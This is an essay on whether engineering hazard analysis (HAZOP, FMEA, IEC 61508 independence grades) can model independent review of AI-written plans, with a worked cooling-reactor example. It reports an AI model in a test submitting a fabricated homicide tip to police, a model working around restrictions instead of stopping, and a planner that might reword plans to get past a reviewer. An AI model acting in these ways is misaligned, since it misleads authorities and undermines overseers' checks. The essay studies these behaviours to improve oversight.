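# Independent hazard analysis of engineering designs as a model for reviewing AI plans

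## What it would mean to review an AI plan as engineers review a design

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a design could cause harm. Engineers carry it out on chemical plants, aircraft and medical devices, preferably before anything is built. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires it for processes that handle highly hazardous chemicals. Two standard methods are HAZOP (hazard and operability study) and FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis). Designers usually take part, but they rarely do the whole analysis themselves, and a formal design review by definition includes people from outside the design team. AI systems now write plans too, and often carry them out. It is an open question whether the engineers' arrangement would work for those plans, with one system writing the plan and another party working out what it would do.

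A small incident from 2026 illustrates what such a review would be for. On July 18, during an automated test, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can submit tips about unsolved killings. The model filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and describing a sighting, near the street named on the page, of someone "matching the description". The site contained no description of the perpetrator, as Anthropic pointed out in a passage relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

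The police later found the message in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached the center that vets tips. Anthropic made the episode public on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action and describes the real-world impact of all the cases as "minimal". According to the police account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable.

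### Who could have foreseen the tip

Anthropic's instructions for the test forbade the model to buy things, open accounts or log in to them, give out personal data, or send anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote them could not know which pages would come up, because the test picked pages at random. The model did have the page in front of it when it acted. The public record doesn't show what, if anything, it had worked out about who would read the message, and the argument doesn't depend on that. The police knew best what a false tip can do to an investigation, but they had never heard of the test.

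So the knowledge that would have exposed the problem was in several places, and as far as the published accounts show, nobody had the job of bringing it together before the form was sent. Anthropic shut the test down when it found the tip, and The Straits Times reports that the company added a validation step for future tests.

A reviewer in the engineers' sense would have seen the task before the model performed it: a page about a murder, a tip form, and the text the model was about to enter. To object, the reviewer would have needed only the ordinary knowledge that a police department receives what people type into the form and may act on it. They would not have needed to know how the model works.

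A flat ban on submitting forms would also have stopped the tip, without anyone having to predict anything. Engineers use plenty of such rules, and checklists are themselves a recognized method of hazard analysis. But a rule only helps with hazards that somebody thought of when writing it, and the test's instructions show how a sensible-looking list of prohibitions can leave a gap. Broad rules can also block harmless actions. A search box is a form too, so the ban would need exceptions, and someone would have to get those right.

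A reviewer could have examined either of two plans in the Philadelphia case. The first is the test procedure, which was to send a model to random webpages and let it perform tasks there. An engineer could have gone through that procedure once, in advance, and asked what would follow if a page belonged to a hospital, a court or a police force, which is close to what hazard analysts do with a chemical plant. The second plan is the task that the model made up for this particular page. That task did not exist until the page came up, so a reviewer would have had to examine it, and each task after it, while the test was running. A committee can review the procedure but could hardly keep up with the tasks, which is one reason why proposals for reviewing AI plans often use a second AI system as the reviewer.

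### The terms

A *plan* is a written course of action that people or machines could carry out, including a design to be built. If an AI agent decides on each click only as it makes it, a reviewer has nothing to examine except the next click. A review therefore needs a written plan and a pause to read it before it is carried out. Engineers get both with little extra effort because their drawings exist long before construction begins.

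The *planner* is the AI system that produces the plan. The *reviewer* is a person, a team or another AI system that examines what the plan may cause. *Separation* means giving these two jobs to different parties.

A *hazard* is a condition or event that can lead to harm. In Philadelphia, the hazard was an automated process that could send invented text to a form investigators rely on. The harm would have been hours lost on a false lead, or a family hearing of a witness who did not exist. No harm occurred because the message ended up in spam, but the hazard still existed, so "minimal impact" doesn't settle whether anyone should have caught the problem. *Hazard analysis* is the search for hazards in a design or plan, together with their causes and consequences. A good analysis would have listed this hazard whether or not the site had a working spam filter.

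Hazard analysis examines a plan while there is still time to change it, while monitoring tracks actions as they happen or afterwards. Anthropic's main response to the incidents in its report combined monitoring with a restriction. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures "reliably catch" such behavior. Hazard analysis and monitoring can be used together, as in a chemical plant, which has both a HAZOP report and alarms.

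A *side effect* is a consequence of a plan that is not part of its stated goal. Side effects and hazards only partly overlap. Most side effects are harmless, such as the line that a visit to a webpage leaves in a server's log. Some hazards come from the goal itself. A plan to demolish a bridge, for example, is dangerous mainly because of the demolition.

Whether the false tip was a side effect depends on how the goal is worded. If the goal was to perform an example task, the tip seems to be a side effect, since misinforming the police was no part of that goal. But if the model explicitly set itself the task of submitting a tip, then submitting it was the goal, and only its effect on the police was a side effect. This complicates assigning the goal to one party and the side effects to another, because someone must first decide which is which.

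Finally, a *world model* is whatever a planner or reviewer uses to predict what would happen if someone carried out the plan. It is always incomplete. It can be explicit, such as a computer simulation or a set of equations, or implicit, such as thirty years of experience with pumps or the regularities a neural network has learned in training.

### Three claims that people run together

The planner writes a plan to achieve its goal. Before anyone acts on the plan, a separate reviewer reads it and asks what else it would do, including whom it would affect, what it might break, and what would happen if a step went wrong. The reviewer returns a list of hazards. The planner then revises the plan, or a person with the authority to decide either rejects it or knowingly accepts the risk. Versions of this proposal differ over whether the reviewer can block a plan or only comment on it, and whether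 it sees the planner's reasoning or only the finished plan.

Someone who defends this proposal may be defending any of three claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The most modest claim is that **the reviewer adds safety**, meaning that fewer harmful plans go ahead when a reviewer is added to the same planner. This requires the reviewer to catch some hazards that the planner missed, someone to act on the findings, and the planner not to become so much more careless that the gain is lost. These conditions are not guaranteed, but they are fairly undemanding.

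A much bolder claim is that **the planner may then ignore side effects**. Designers of the planner could let it pursue the goal and nothing else, and leave the rest to the reviewer. It is tempting to think that this follows from the modest claim. A little arithmetic shows that it doesn't. Say a plan reaches the reviewer with *n* serious hazards in it, and the reviewer finds a share *d* of them, all of which someone then removes. The number left is

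*n* × (1 − *d*).

Now take some invented numbers. A careful planner leaves 2 hazards in its plan, a planner that pays no attention to side effects leaves 20, and the reviewer finds half of whatever is there:

| | No reviewer | Reviewer finds half |
|---|---|---|
| Careful planner | 2 | 1 |
| Planner that ignores side effects | 20 | 10 |

The reviewer helps in both rows, so the modest claim is true in this example. It removes far more hazards from the careless planner's work, so it would look very useful to anyone counting its findings. Yet the careless planner with a reviewer still leaves five times as many hazards as the careful planner without one. The reviewer would have to find 90 percent of the careless planner's hazards to bring the two level. In general, if the careful planner leaves *c* hazards and the careless one leaves *g*, the careless planner with a reviewer leaves fewer hazards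 than the careful planner without one only when *d* is greater than 1 − *c*/*g*. If both planners have the same reviewer, the careless one leaves more hazards unless the reviewer misses nothing.

The calculation treats all hazards as equally bad and assumes that the reviewer does equally well against both planners. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right. A careless planner's hazards may be cruder and easier to spot, which would support the bold claim, but there may also be so many that the reviewer runs out of time, which would weaken it.

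Another claim is that **the whole arrangement needs less world modeling**. The planner is supposed to need only knowledge that bears on its goal, and the reviewer only knowledge that bears on harm, so that two narrow models require less knowledge in total than one broad one. This could be false even if all the claims above are true. Review might work so well that the planner can ignore side effects, but only because the reviewer has as large a model of the world as a careful planner would have needed. Separating the roles would then move the knowledge to the reviewer without reducing the amount needed. In the Philadelphia case, dividing the roles would only have changed who had to know that police departments read their tip forms.

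Separation might still reduce how much any *single* system has to know, without reducing the total. Some people would want that anyway, on the grounds that a planner with no detailed model of people or institutions would find it harder to manipulate them. This weaker claim needs its own argument, separate from the one about the total.

### Where opinion divides

There are broadly three positions on how to look for hazards in an AI plan. The first is to separate the roles, so that the planner pursues its goal and a reviewer with no stake in that goal examines the consequences. The second is that a separate reviewer is welcome but cannot make up for a careless planner. The third is that the search for hazards should be part of the planning, so that it can guide each choice as the plan takes shape.

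Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact, and the engineering record has something to offer on each.

One issue is what the reviewer must model. A false tip is an easy case because the relevant knowledge fits in a sentence. Reviewing a plan to change a bank's software or a river's course would require much more knowledge, and whether the claim about total world modeling holds depends on how much more.

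Another is the share of hazards that reviewers find, which is *d* in the arithmetic above. A careless planner might be tolerable if reviewers find 95 percent of hazards, but it looks like a poor choice if they find only 50 percent.

The size of *d* depends on whether planner and reviewer miss the same hazards. The hazards that reach the reviewer are the ones the planner left in, so a reviewer with a good record on hazards in general may do poorly on these. A second model checking the Philadelphia task against the same list of prohibitions might well have let the tip through, because the list did not cover forms. This would be a *shared error*, a hazard that planner and reviewer both miss for the same reason, and adding a third or fourth model with the same list would not have helped.

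Finally, adding a reviewer may change how the planner behaves, and so change *n*. The planner may take less care, or more. If its training rewards plans that pass, it may also get better at writing plans that pass, whether or not they are safe. Anthropic described most of the behaviors in its October report as "persistence". According to Fortune, it meant that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. A reviewer's objection is also a restriction, and a planner with that habit might respond by removing the hazard or by rewording the plan until the reviewer no longer objected.

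## How HAZOP and FMEA trace the consequences of a design

HAZOP and FMEA are both methods for going through a design piece by piece and recording what could go wrong. A HAZOP team starts with a deviation from how the design is meant to work, such as cooling water that stops flowing, and works back to its causes and forward to its consequences. An FMEA analyst starts with the failure of a part, such as a pump, and works up to the effect on the whole system. Both methods provide a routine set of questions that the people doing the analysis must answer.

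### From a phenol plant to an international standard

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company. Managers there liked a technique called critical examination, in which they questioned each element of a decision and asked for alternatives. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, Ken Gee, a production manager, tried it on the design of a new phenol plant, an exercise usually dated to 1963. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) reports that three people met three days a week for four months. They ended up asking about deviations more than alternatives, and they found many hazards and operating problems that nobody had foreseen. Trevor Kletz, who later became ICI's safety adviser and an enthusiastic advocate of the method, regarded this as the first recognizable HAZOP.

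Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, gives a different account, in which the phenol study took place in 1964 and was only the starting point. Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell ran the first trial of the developed method in 1968, on the boiler plant of a unit named Olefines V. ICI had been building much larger plants than before, and some of them barely worked. One para-xylene plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned a vinyl acetate plant within six months of starting it up. The two accounts differ mainly over how developed a method has to be before it counts as HAZOP. In both, the engineers wanted plants to run properly as well as safely, which is why the name includes the word "operability".

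Companies other than ICI took up HAZOP in the 1970s. Some writers, including Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, mistakenly date its origin to that decade. H. G. Lawley of ICI published the first paper on the method in the open literature, "Operability Studies and Hazard Analysis", in 1974. On June 1 of that year, an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. ICI staff taught the first course for outsiders soon afterwards, and it was full. A British industry guide followed in 1977. The International Electrotechnical Commission issued a HAZOP standard, IEC 61882, in 2001 and revised it in 2016. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) is the British printing of the first edition and contains the full procedure and half a dozen worked examples.

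### What the team needs before it starts

The central document in a HAZOP is the piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of every pipe, valve, pump, sensor and controller and the connections between them. *HAZOP* (Rausand, 2005) also lists layout drawings, data sheets for equipment and materials, heat and material balances, and provisional operating instructions, including those for start-up and emergency shutdown. Someone should correct any errors in the drawings before the study, because the team will examine only what is on them.

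Rausand points out that a HAZOP team should meet early enough to influence the design but needs a nearly complete design to work on. The usual compromise is a late check, which BSI recommends holding just before the designers freeze the design. However, D. A. Lihou observes in *The Role of HAZOPS in Getting It Right First Time* that when a HAZOP of the detailed drawings exposes a fault in the basic concept, cost often limits what anyone can do about it.

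The study leader, who runs the meetings of a small team of engineers and operators, then divides the drawing into *nodes*, such as a vessel or a length of pipe with its pump. Complex or very dangerous systems need smaller nodes. Each node should be small enough for the team to state its purpose in a sentence, which they write down as the *design intent*. BSI suggests building this sentence from four elements: a material, an activity, a source and a destination.

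Next come the guide words. The first seven in this table are the basic set, and the last four deal with time and order.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| NO | The intended thing does not happen at all | No flow |
| MORE | A quantity is too high | Higher temperature |
| LESS | A quantity is too low | Lower pressure |
| AS WELL AS | Something extra happens | Impurities arrive with the feed |
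| PART OF | Only some of the intention happens | One of two ingredients arrives |
| REVERSE | The opposite happens | Liquid flows backward |
| OTHER THAN | Something else happens instead | The wrong material arrives |
| EARLY | Something happens too soon by the clock | Cooling starts too soon |
| LATE | Something happens too late by the clock | Cooling starts too late |
| BEFORE | A step comes too soon in the sequence | Heating precedes mixing |
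| AFTER | A step comes too late in the sequence | Mixing follows heating |

The team combines each guide word with each quantity that matters at the node, such as flow, temperature, pressure or level. Five quantities and eleven guide words make 55 pairs, some of them meaningless. Mike Lihou's *Hazard & Operability Studies* notes that "no temperature" would mean absolute zero. The team should skip such pairs, but Crawley recalls studies in which the chairperson recited every pair "in a staccato manner". Crawley also warns that a tired team can lose its concentration within five minutes, and that the leader should then stop, even in the middle of a node. Rausand limits a session to two hours.

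For each deviation that could happen, the team fills in a worksheet row with the causes, the consequences, the safeguards already in the design, and any action needed. Beginners tend to confuse deviations with their causes. For example, "no flow" is a deviation, and "the pump fails" is one possible cause of it. A team that starts from the pump failure may miss other causes of no flow, such as a closed valve or a blocked pipe.

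### One node: cooling water to a reactor

A hypothetical reactor holds 6,000 kilograms of liquid at 80 °C, and the reaction inside it gives off 200 kilowatts of heat. A pump draws water from the basin of a cooling tower and sends it through a control valve into a jacket around the reactor. The water leaves through a return pipe that other reactors share. A sensor measures the temperature of the liquid, and a controller opens the valve wider when the temperature rises. The same sensor sets off an alarm at 90 °C. At 110 °C the solvent begins to decompose, which produces gas and more heat.

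The node is the line from the basin to the jacket, and its intent is to carry 20 cubic meters of water an hour, at 25 °C, from one to the other. After an hour's discussion of the flow, three rows of the worksheet might look like this:

| Deviation | Possible causes | Consequences without safeguards | Safeguards | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO flow | Pump stops; control valve sticks shut; operator leaves a hand valve closed | Liquid reaches 110 °C in about 13 minutes | Temperature alarm at 90 °C | Add a low-flow alarm and an automatic trip that injects an inhibitor |
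| LESS flow | Debris clogs the strainer; pump wears | Liquid reaches 110 °C in about 40 minutes once the control valve can open no further | Temperature alarm at 90 °C | Add an alarm for a control valve that is almost fully open |
| REVERSE flow | Pump stops while the return pipe stays under pressure | Weak cooling with warm water; pump may spin backward | None | Fit a non-return valve, then examine NO flow again |

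Anyone who can read the drawing and has worked with pumps could fill in the causes. The consequences are harder because the drawing shows the pipes but not what happens inside the reactor, so somebody has to predict the physical effects.

Take NO flow. Without cooling, the liquid warms at a rate equal to the heat produced divided by the mass times the specific heat. If the specific heat is 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, this is

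200 / (6,000 × 2) = 1/60 °C per second,

or one degree a minute. At that pace the liquid would need 30 minutes to get from 80 to 110 °C, and the alarm at 90 °C would leave the operator 20 of them. But most reactions go faster as they get hotter. If this one doubles its rate with every 10 °C, which is a common rule of thumb, then the temperature *T* rises at

2^((*T* − 80)/10) degrees per minute.

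On this assumption the liquid reaches 90 °C after about 7 minutes and 110 °C after a little under 13, so the operator has between five and six minutes. Someone who considered only the plumbing, and not the chemistry, would have judged the alarm adequate. The calculation ignores heat lost to the surroundings and assumes that the ingredients don't run out.

The team should write down the consequence of a fault as if there were no alarm, and only then consider whether any alarm is good enough. Mike Lihou gives the example of a valve that can close by mistake and has an alarm in the control room. Because of the alarm, the team may be tempted to write "minimal consequences" and move on. Further analysis might show that the closed valve leads to a leak and a risk of fire unless someone corrects it within three minutes, which gives an operator little time to notice the alarm, understand it and act.

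The effect of LESS flow is harder to see. As debris collects in the strainer, the controller opens the valve wider to compensate, so the temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open. Suppose the flow then drops a little further, so that the water carries away 180 kilowatts instead of 200. The reactor runs away here too, instead of settling a few degrees hotter. Between 80 and 90 °C, the heat from the reaction doubles, but the heat passing into the water grows by only about a fifth, because it depends on the difference in temperature between the liquid and the water. The runaway takes about 40 minutes, and the first ten degrees take more than 30 of them, so an operator watching the display would see a slow drift for half an hour and then have about nine minutes left.

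REVERSE flow requires the pump to stop while the water in the shared return pipe stays under pressure. Water that other reactors have already warmed then enters the jacket from the wrong end. How much cooling it provides depends on pressures elsewhere in the plant, which the drawing of this node doesn't show. The water also runs back through the pump and may turn it the wrong way, and restarting a pump in that state can damage it. The standard remedy is a non-return valve, which BSI suggests in its introductory example, where the contents of a reactor could flow back into a supply tank. But adding the valve changes the NO flow row, because the valve could stick shut and because a stopped pump would now mean no cooling at all instead of a little. BSI advises the project manager to consider recalling the team once the design is revised, to make sure that the changes have not introduced new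 hazards.

Too much cooling water can indirectly cause a reactor to overheat. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers warns in *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction* (AIChE, 2018) that a reaction slows down when it gets too cold, so unreacted material builds up. If the temperature then rises, all of that material can react, and the heat may be more than the cooling system can remove. AIChE's example is a batch reactor at a British dye factory that exploded in 1996, after the process had run for many years without a problem. The top of the reactor landed about 150 meters away, but nobody was hurt. A HAZOP team that didn't know about this mechanism could correctly apply the guide word MORE to cooling water flow and still write "no consequence".

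The NO flow row also matches a real accident. On December 19, 2007, at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, a reactor had reached 182 °C when the operator found that the cooling water would not start. The reaction kept producing hydrogen, faster than a one-inch vent line could release it, and the rising heat set off a second reaction, between the solvent and sodium, that nobody at the company had known about (Willey, 2021). The second reaction began at about 199 °C, 17 degrees above the temperature at which the operator needed the water, and the reactor burst about ten minutes after the first report of trouble. Four people died and 32 were injured, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). The cooling probably failed because of a blockage in the water pipe or a failed valve, according to EHS Today's *CSB*.

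A HAZOP team would have written "no flow" and "blocked pipe" on its worksheet almost at once. It could have added "explosion" only if someone knew about the second reaction or was uneasy enough about the chemistry to ask for a laboratory test. A team can ask for one because a HAZOP report may list open questions along with the hazards, each with the name of the person who has to answer it.

Sometimes a guide word leads to a calculation that nobody would otherwise have made. Crawley gives the example of a team that examined drilling on the Clyde oil platform in 1984. Drilling mud can bring gas up from the rock, and a vessel on the platform separates the gas from the mud, with a column of liquid as a seal. The team realized that a large rush of gas could blow the seal out, so the designers deepened it. Their figures included the likely porosity of the rock under the seabed, which the team's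 drawing did not cover. On the Deepwater Horizon, which had an off-the-shelf separator, gas did blow the seal out in 2010 and spread into the drilling area. Crawley thinks, with hindsight, that the changes made on Clyde could have reduced the damage.

### Plans and procedures

A plan is usually a sequence of steps, and HAZOP can analyze those too, treating each instruction as a node. Another of BSI's examples is a 13-step procedure for making a plastic component, in which one step is to add half a kilogram of hardener to a resin. The component won't set if there is too little hardener, and it becomes brittle and may fail catastrophically if there is too much. The scales were already checked weekly, but the team decided that this was not enough and looked into buying the hardener in bags pre-weighed by the supplier.

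Of the four extra guide words, EARLY and LATE cover mistakes in timing, and BEFORE and AFTER cover mistakes in the order of the steps. If the worker washes out the blender before emptying it, the batch is ruined even if every step happens on time. If the worker does everything in the right order but takes ten minutes to pour, the mixture may set in the wrong place. But a whole shift can run an hour late without doing any harm.

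Crawley writes that HAZOP teams in the 1980s tended to treat batch processes like continuous ones, and so missed some of the possible outcomes. Each step of a batch process needs its own examination, with its own guide words. When a later team examined a written procedure for adding chemicals to a batch, it unexpectedly concluded that the procedure was dangerous even when followed perfectly.

BSI's example closest to an AI agent's plan is probably the evacuation plan for an offshore oil platform. The worksheet covers the first stage, the general alarm. If the alarm sounds too late, some people may find their way out blocked. For OTHER THAN, the team considered that the system might sound the signal to abandon the platform by mistake, in which case some of the crew might actually leave. The team could find no sensible meaning for REVERSE when applied to an alarm, but while looking for one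 it noticed that the plan had no "all clear" signal. It recommended adding one, although nothing had gone wrong with any existing part of the plan.

### FMEA: from the failed part upward

FMEA is older than HAZOP. The US military described it in November 1949 in MIL-P-1629, a procedure for judging how equipment failures would affect a mission. NASA used it in the Apollo program, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

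In FMEA, the analyst begins with a list of parts and writes down what each one does and how it can fail (its *failure modes*). A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak. The analyst then traces the effect of each failure mode on the part's immediate surroundings, then on the assembly it belongs to, and then on the whole system. The analyst also records how anyone would notice the failure, what in the design compensates for it, and how severe the final effect is. The 1980 military standard MIL-STD-1629A has four classes of severity, from catastrophic to minor.

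Three rows for the cooling system of the invented reactor might read:

| Failure mode | Local effect | Effect on the cooling system | Effect on the reactor | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump stops | No pressure at the control valve | No water reaches the jacket | Liquid reaches 110 °C in about 13 minutes | Temperature alarm after about 7 minutes |
| Control valve sticks half open | Controller cannot change the flow | Cooling cannot keep up if more heat appears | None at first; runaway if the reaction speeds up | Nobody notices until the temperature rises |
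| Temperature sensor reads 15 °C too low | Controller receives a wrong temperature | Valve stays too far closed | Liquid is hotter than the display shows | Alarm sounds only when the liquid is really at 105 °C |

The sensor row shows that one sensor serves both the controller and the alarm, so the fault that causes the overheating also delays the warning. A HAZOP team could have missed this weakness, because they would have found it as a cause of LESS flow only if someone thought of it. In an FMEA the sensor is on the list of parts, so the analyst has to consider it. But filling in the column for the effect on the reactor takes the same knowledge of chemistry as the HAZOP worksheet. Without it, the analyst would trace the failure only as far as "no water reaches the jacket."

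FMEA is weaker at finding accidents in which no part fails. An operator may add the ingredients in the wrong order while every pump and valve works as it should, and a list of failed parts is unlikely to lead the analyst to that mistake. STPA, a more recent method, deals with such cases by looking for unsafe control actions. An FMEA also normally covers one failure at a time, so to study combinations, analysts usually draw a fault tree, a diagram of the ways in which several failures together could produce one accident. BSI recommends combining the methods. If a HAZOP shows that a lot depends on one piece of equipment, analysts can follow it with an FMEA of that piece.

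### The risk priority number

An FMEA of a car can run to thousands of rows, and no company can act on all of them. For a long time the industry ranked them by the *risk priority number*. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and for detection, where 10 means that the checks in place would almost certainly miss it. It then multiplies:

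risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and teams commonly started with the highest numbers. This order can put a moderate nuisance ahead of a failure that could kill someone. If the deadly failure is rare and the checks usually catch it, it scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. If the nuisance is moderately common and moderately hard to catch, it scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

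This could even be the right order, if the deadly failure is rare enough. But the scores don't justify that conclusion, because the ratings are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is two and a half times as bad, as multiplying the ratings assumes. Very different failures can also get the same score. A score of 60, for example, can come from 24 different combinations of ratings, some with a severity of 10 and others with a severity of 1. And although the scale runs to 1,000, only 120 different values can occur, so a gap between two scores may mean very little.

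In 2019 the American and German automotive industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with an *action priority*. The team gives the same three ratings but looks up the combination in a table, which assigns it a high, medium or low priority. Severity carries the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must improve the design or its checks, or justify in writing why the existing ones are enough. Ratings of 10, 4 and 2, whose product is 80, now get a high priority, while 5, 5 and 4, whose product is 100, get a low one. The deadly failure that scored 40 and the nuisance that scored 64 both get a low priority, so neither now ranks above the other.

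Numerical ratings can work if each step on the scale has a definite meaning. For HAZOP studies, D. A. Lihou rates the severity of consequences from 0 to 4 and sets a target that an event of severity *S* should happen less than once in 10^*S* years. A catastrophe, rated 4, should therefore happen less than once in 10,000 years. Because the targets are explicit, people who dispute them know what they disagree about.

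### What both methods take as given

Both methods need a finished or nearly finished design that does not change afterward. At Flixborough, the company had replaced a damaged reactor with a temporary pipe, which failed. No study of the original drawings could have found that hazard. Mocellin and colleagues regard the control of later changes as the main lesson of the disaster, and companies that use HAZOP now commonly examine modifications as well as new plants.

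Both methods also require someone to decide where the system ends. Within that boundary, the team or analyst examines one piece at a time. BSI admits that a serious hazard may lie in the interaction of several pieces, and that a deviation in one place may have its cause in another. The team is supposed to carry the implications from node to node, but "in practice this is frequently not done". Crawley describes a tank on an offshore platform that collapsed because a little water had collected in a vent pipe and sealed it. The drawings showed the pipe's slope, but investigators worked out what had happened only when they ran a HAZOP on the connected tanks after the accident. Crawley doubts that an ordinary HAZOP beforehand would have caught the problem.

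Neither HAZOP nor FMEA contains any physics. HAZOP's guide words are the same for a dairy and a phosgene plant, so the participants have to know what milk or phosgene does when it gets too warm. This works well enough for familiar processes, because engineers have measured the properties of the materials and seen most of the accidents. The people at T2 did not know about the second reaction, and they could not have learned of it from any arrangement of guide words.

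According to BSI, a study's success depends on the leader's ability and the team's knowledge and experience. Yet a completed worksheet looks much the same whether or not the team understood the plant. Mocellin and colleagues argue that because HAZOP relies on rules of thumb rather than an algorithm, its formal structure can give people a false sense that they have covered everything.

In 2001, BSI objected to software that took over the leader's role. Some packages worked through a ready-made checklist of guide words and plant elements, and their printouts looked like those of a real HAZOP. BSI granted that such a program would identify many hazards, but discouraged using it to replace the leader entirely, because it did not derive its questions from the system under study. This criticism applies to fixed checklists and does not settle whether a program that can read the drawings of an unfamiliar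 plant and work out what might happen there could do the job.

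## How independent engineering reviewers are of the designers

A HAZOP worksheet can contain only what the people in the room know or can find out, so it matters who they are. The designers are on the panel, and the leader may be the only member who is independent of the project. Engineers also have more independent kinds of review, up to having a separate firm repeat the calculations, but these usually cover narrower questions than a HAZOP does.

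### Who sits on a HAZOP or FMEA team

BSI recommends a HAZOP team of at least four people and rarely more than seven. The study leader should be "not closely associated with the design team and the project". A designer explains how the design works, how a given deviation could arise, and how the system would respond. A user describes the equipment's operating conditions and how dangerous the deviation would be under them. Specialists, a recorder and someone from maintenance join as needed. BSI says the team should always include the viewpoints of both designer and user, and if a contractor designed the plant, both the contractor and the client should send people.

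This gives the designer a large part in the analysis. For the invented reactor, the leader would ask what happens when the cooling water stops, and the designer would probably answer first, so the discussion would start from the designer's account of the plant. An operator might then object that the alarm goes off so often that everyone ignores it, and a chemist might ask how fast the reaction speeds up.

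The designer also sets the standard for the review, because the team measures deviations against the design intent, which BSI defines as the behavior that the designer wants or specifies. The leader should make sure that the statement of intent is correct and complete, but BSI says that formally verifying it is outside the scope of the HAZOP. A team can still happen to notice something that the designer should have intended and didn't, like the missing "all clear" signal in the evacuation plan, but the method doesn't reliably reveal such omissions.

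The project manager appoints the HAZOP leader, who doesn't usually have the authority to make anyone act on the findings. The project manager may also authorize the HAZOP team to change the design, and the team may then have to study its own changes.

American law calls for less independence than BSI does, and nothing in its rule on hazardous processes stops the designers from doing the whole analysis. The rule, printed in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, accepts both HAZOP and FMEA and has the same team requirements for each. The team needs expertise in engineering and in operating the process, and it must include at least one employee with experience of that particular process and someone who knows the method. An appendix of guidance adds that the leader "should be impartial", mentions teams as small as two, and lists process design among the kinds of expertise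 members should have.

The rule also requires employers to consult their workers about the analysis and let them read it, to document how they resolved each recommendation, and to have a qualified team update the analysis at least every five years. These requirements make it harder to hide or ignore a finding, but they don't require a reviewer from outside the company.

Employers must also compile a file on the process before the analysis begins. It covers toxicity, reactivity, thermal stability, the effects of accidentally mixing the wrong materials, safe limits for temperature and pressure, and even an evaluation of the consequences of deviating from those limits. The team gets much of its information about the chemistry from the company whose plant it is examining. This saves a lot of work when the file is right, but at T2 Laboratories such a file could hardly have mentioned the second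 reaction, since nobody at the company knew about it.

Design teams often run FMEAs themselves. In the car industry, the engineer responsible for a component usually leads its FMEA, with help from colleagues in testing, manufacturing and quality control. One practical reason is that the analysis requires knowing what every part does and how it might fail, and for a new part, only its designers may know that. But an engineer who overlooked a failure mode while designing the part may well overlook it again in the FMEA.

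### Grades of independence

One widely used standard, IEC 61508, spells out how independent a reviewer has to be. It covers electronic and programmable safety systems, such as the automatic trip that the HAZOP team proposed for the reactor. Such a system needs a *functional safety assessment*, in which someone judges whether it really provides the safety that people are counting on. The worse the possible accident, the further the assessor must stand from the project. A late draft of the first edition, IEC (1997), has these minimum grades:

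| Possible consequence | Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Independent person |
| One death, or serious permanent injuries | 2 | Independent person, or a department if the design is new or complex |
| Several deaths | 3 | Independent department, or an organization if the design is new or complex |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Independent organization |

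For most stages of a project, the grade depends on the consequence, but for the design and construction of the safety system itself, it depends on the safety integrity level. This level expresses how reliable a safety function has to be. According to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a rarely used function at level 1 must fail less than once in every 10 times it is needed, and one at level 4 less than once in every 10,000.

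A companion draft, also IEC (1997), defines an independent person as someone who takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. That person could still work in the same office as the designers. An independent organization has its own management and resources but can belong to the same company. A large manufacturer with a separate safety body may therefore be able to use that body even at level 4, while a small firm may have to hire an outsider to get one independent person. A company can also choose a lower grade of independence than the table recommends if it writes down its reasons.

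The standard has been revised only once, in 2010, and that edition still requires more independence at higher levels, according to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026). A third edition is close to publication, and voting on it ended on November 13, 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The draft in iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) extends the graded independence requirements beyond assessment, with separate tables for verification and validation, the checks that engineers make during and after development.

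However, an assessor from another company may not redo any of the designers' work. Assessors have a right of access to everyone on the project and to all the information and equipment. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) suggests that the project team appoint a contact person to collect the evidence for each item on the assessor's checklist. Lundteigen describes assessments, often by outside firms, that consist of interviews and spot checks of the main documents, including the HAZOP. One or two people spend a few days preparing and another day or two on site. In the process industries, the plant's owner is responsible for making sure the assessment takes place, so the owner or a supplier normally pays for it.

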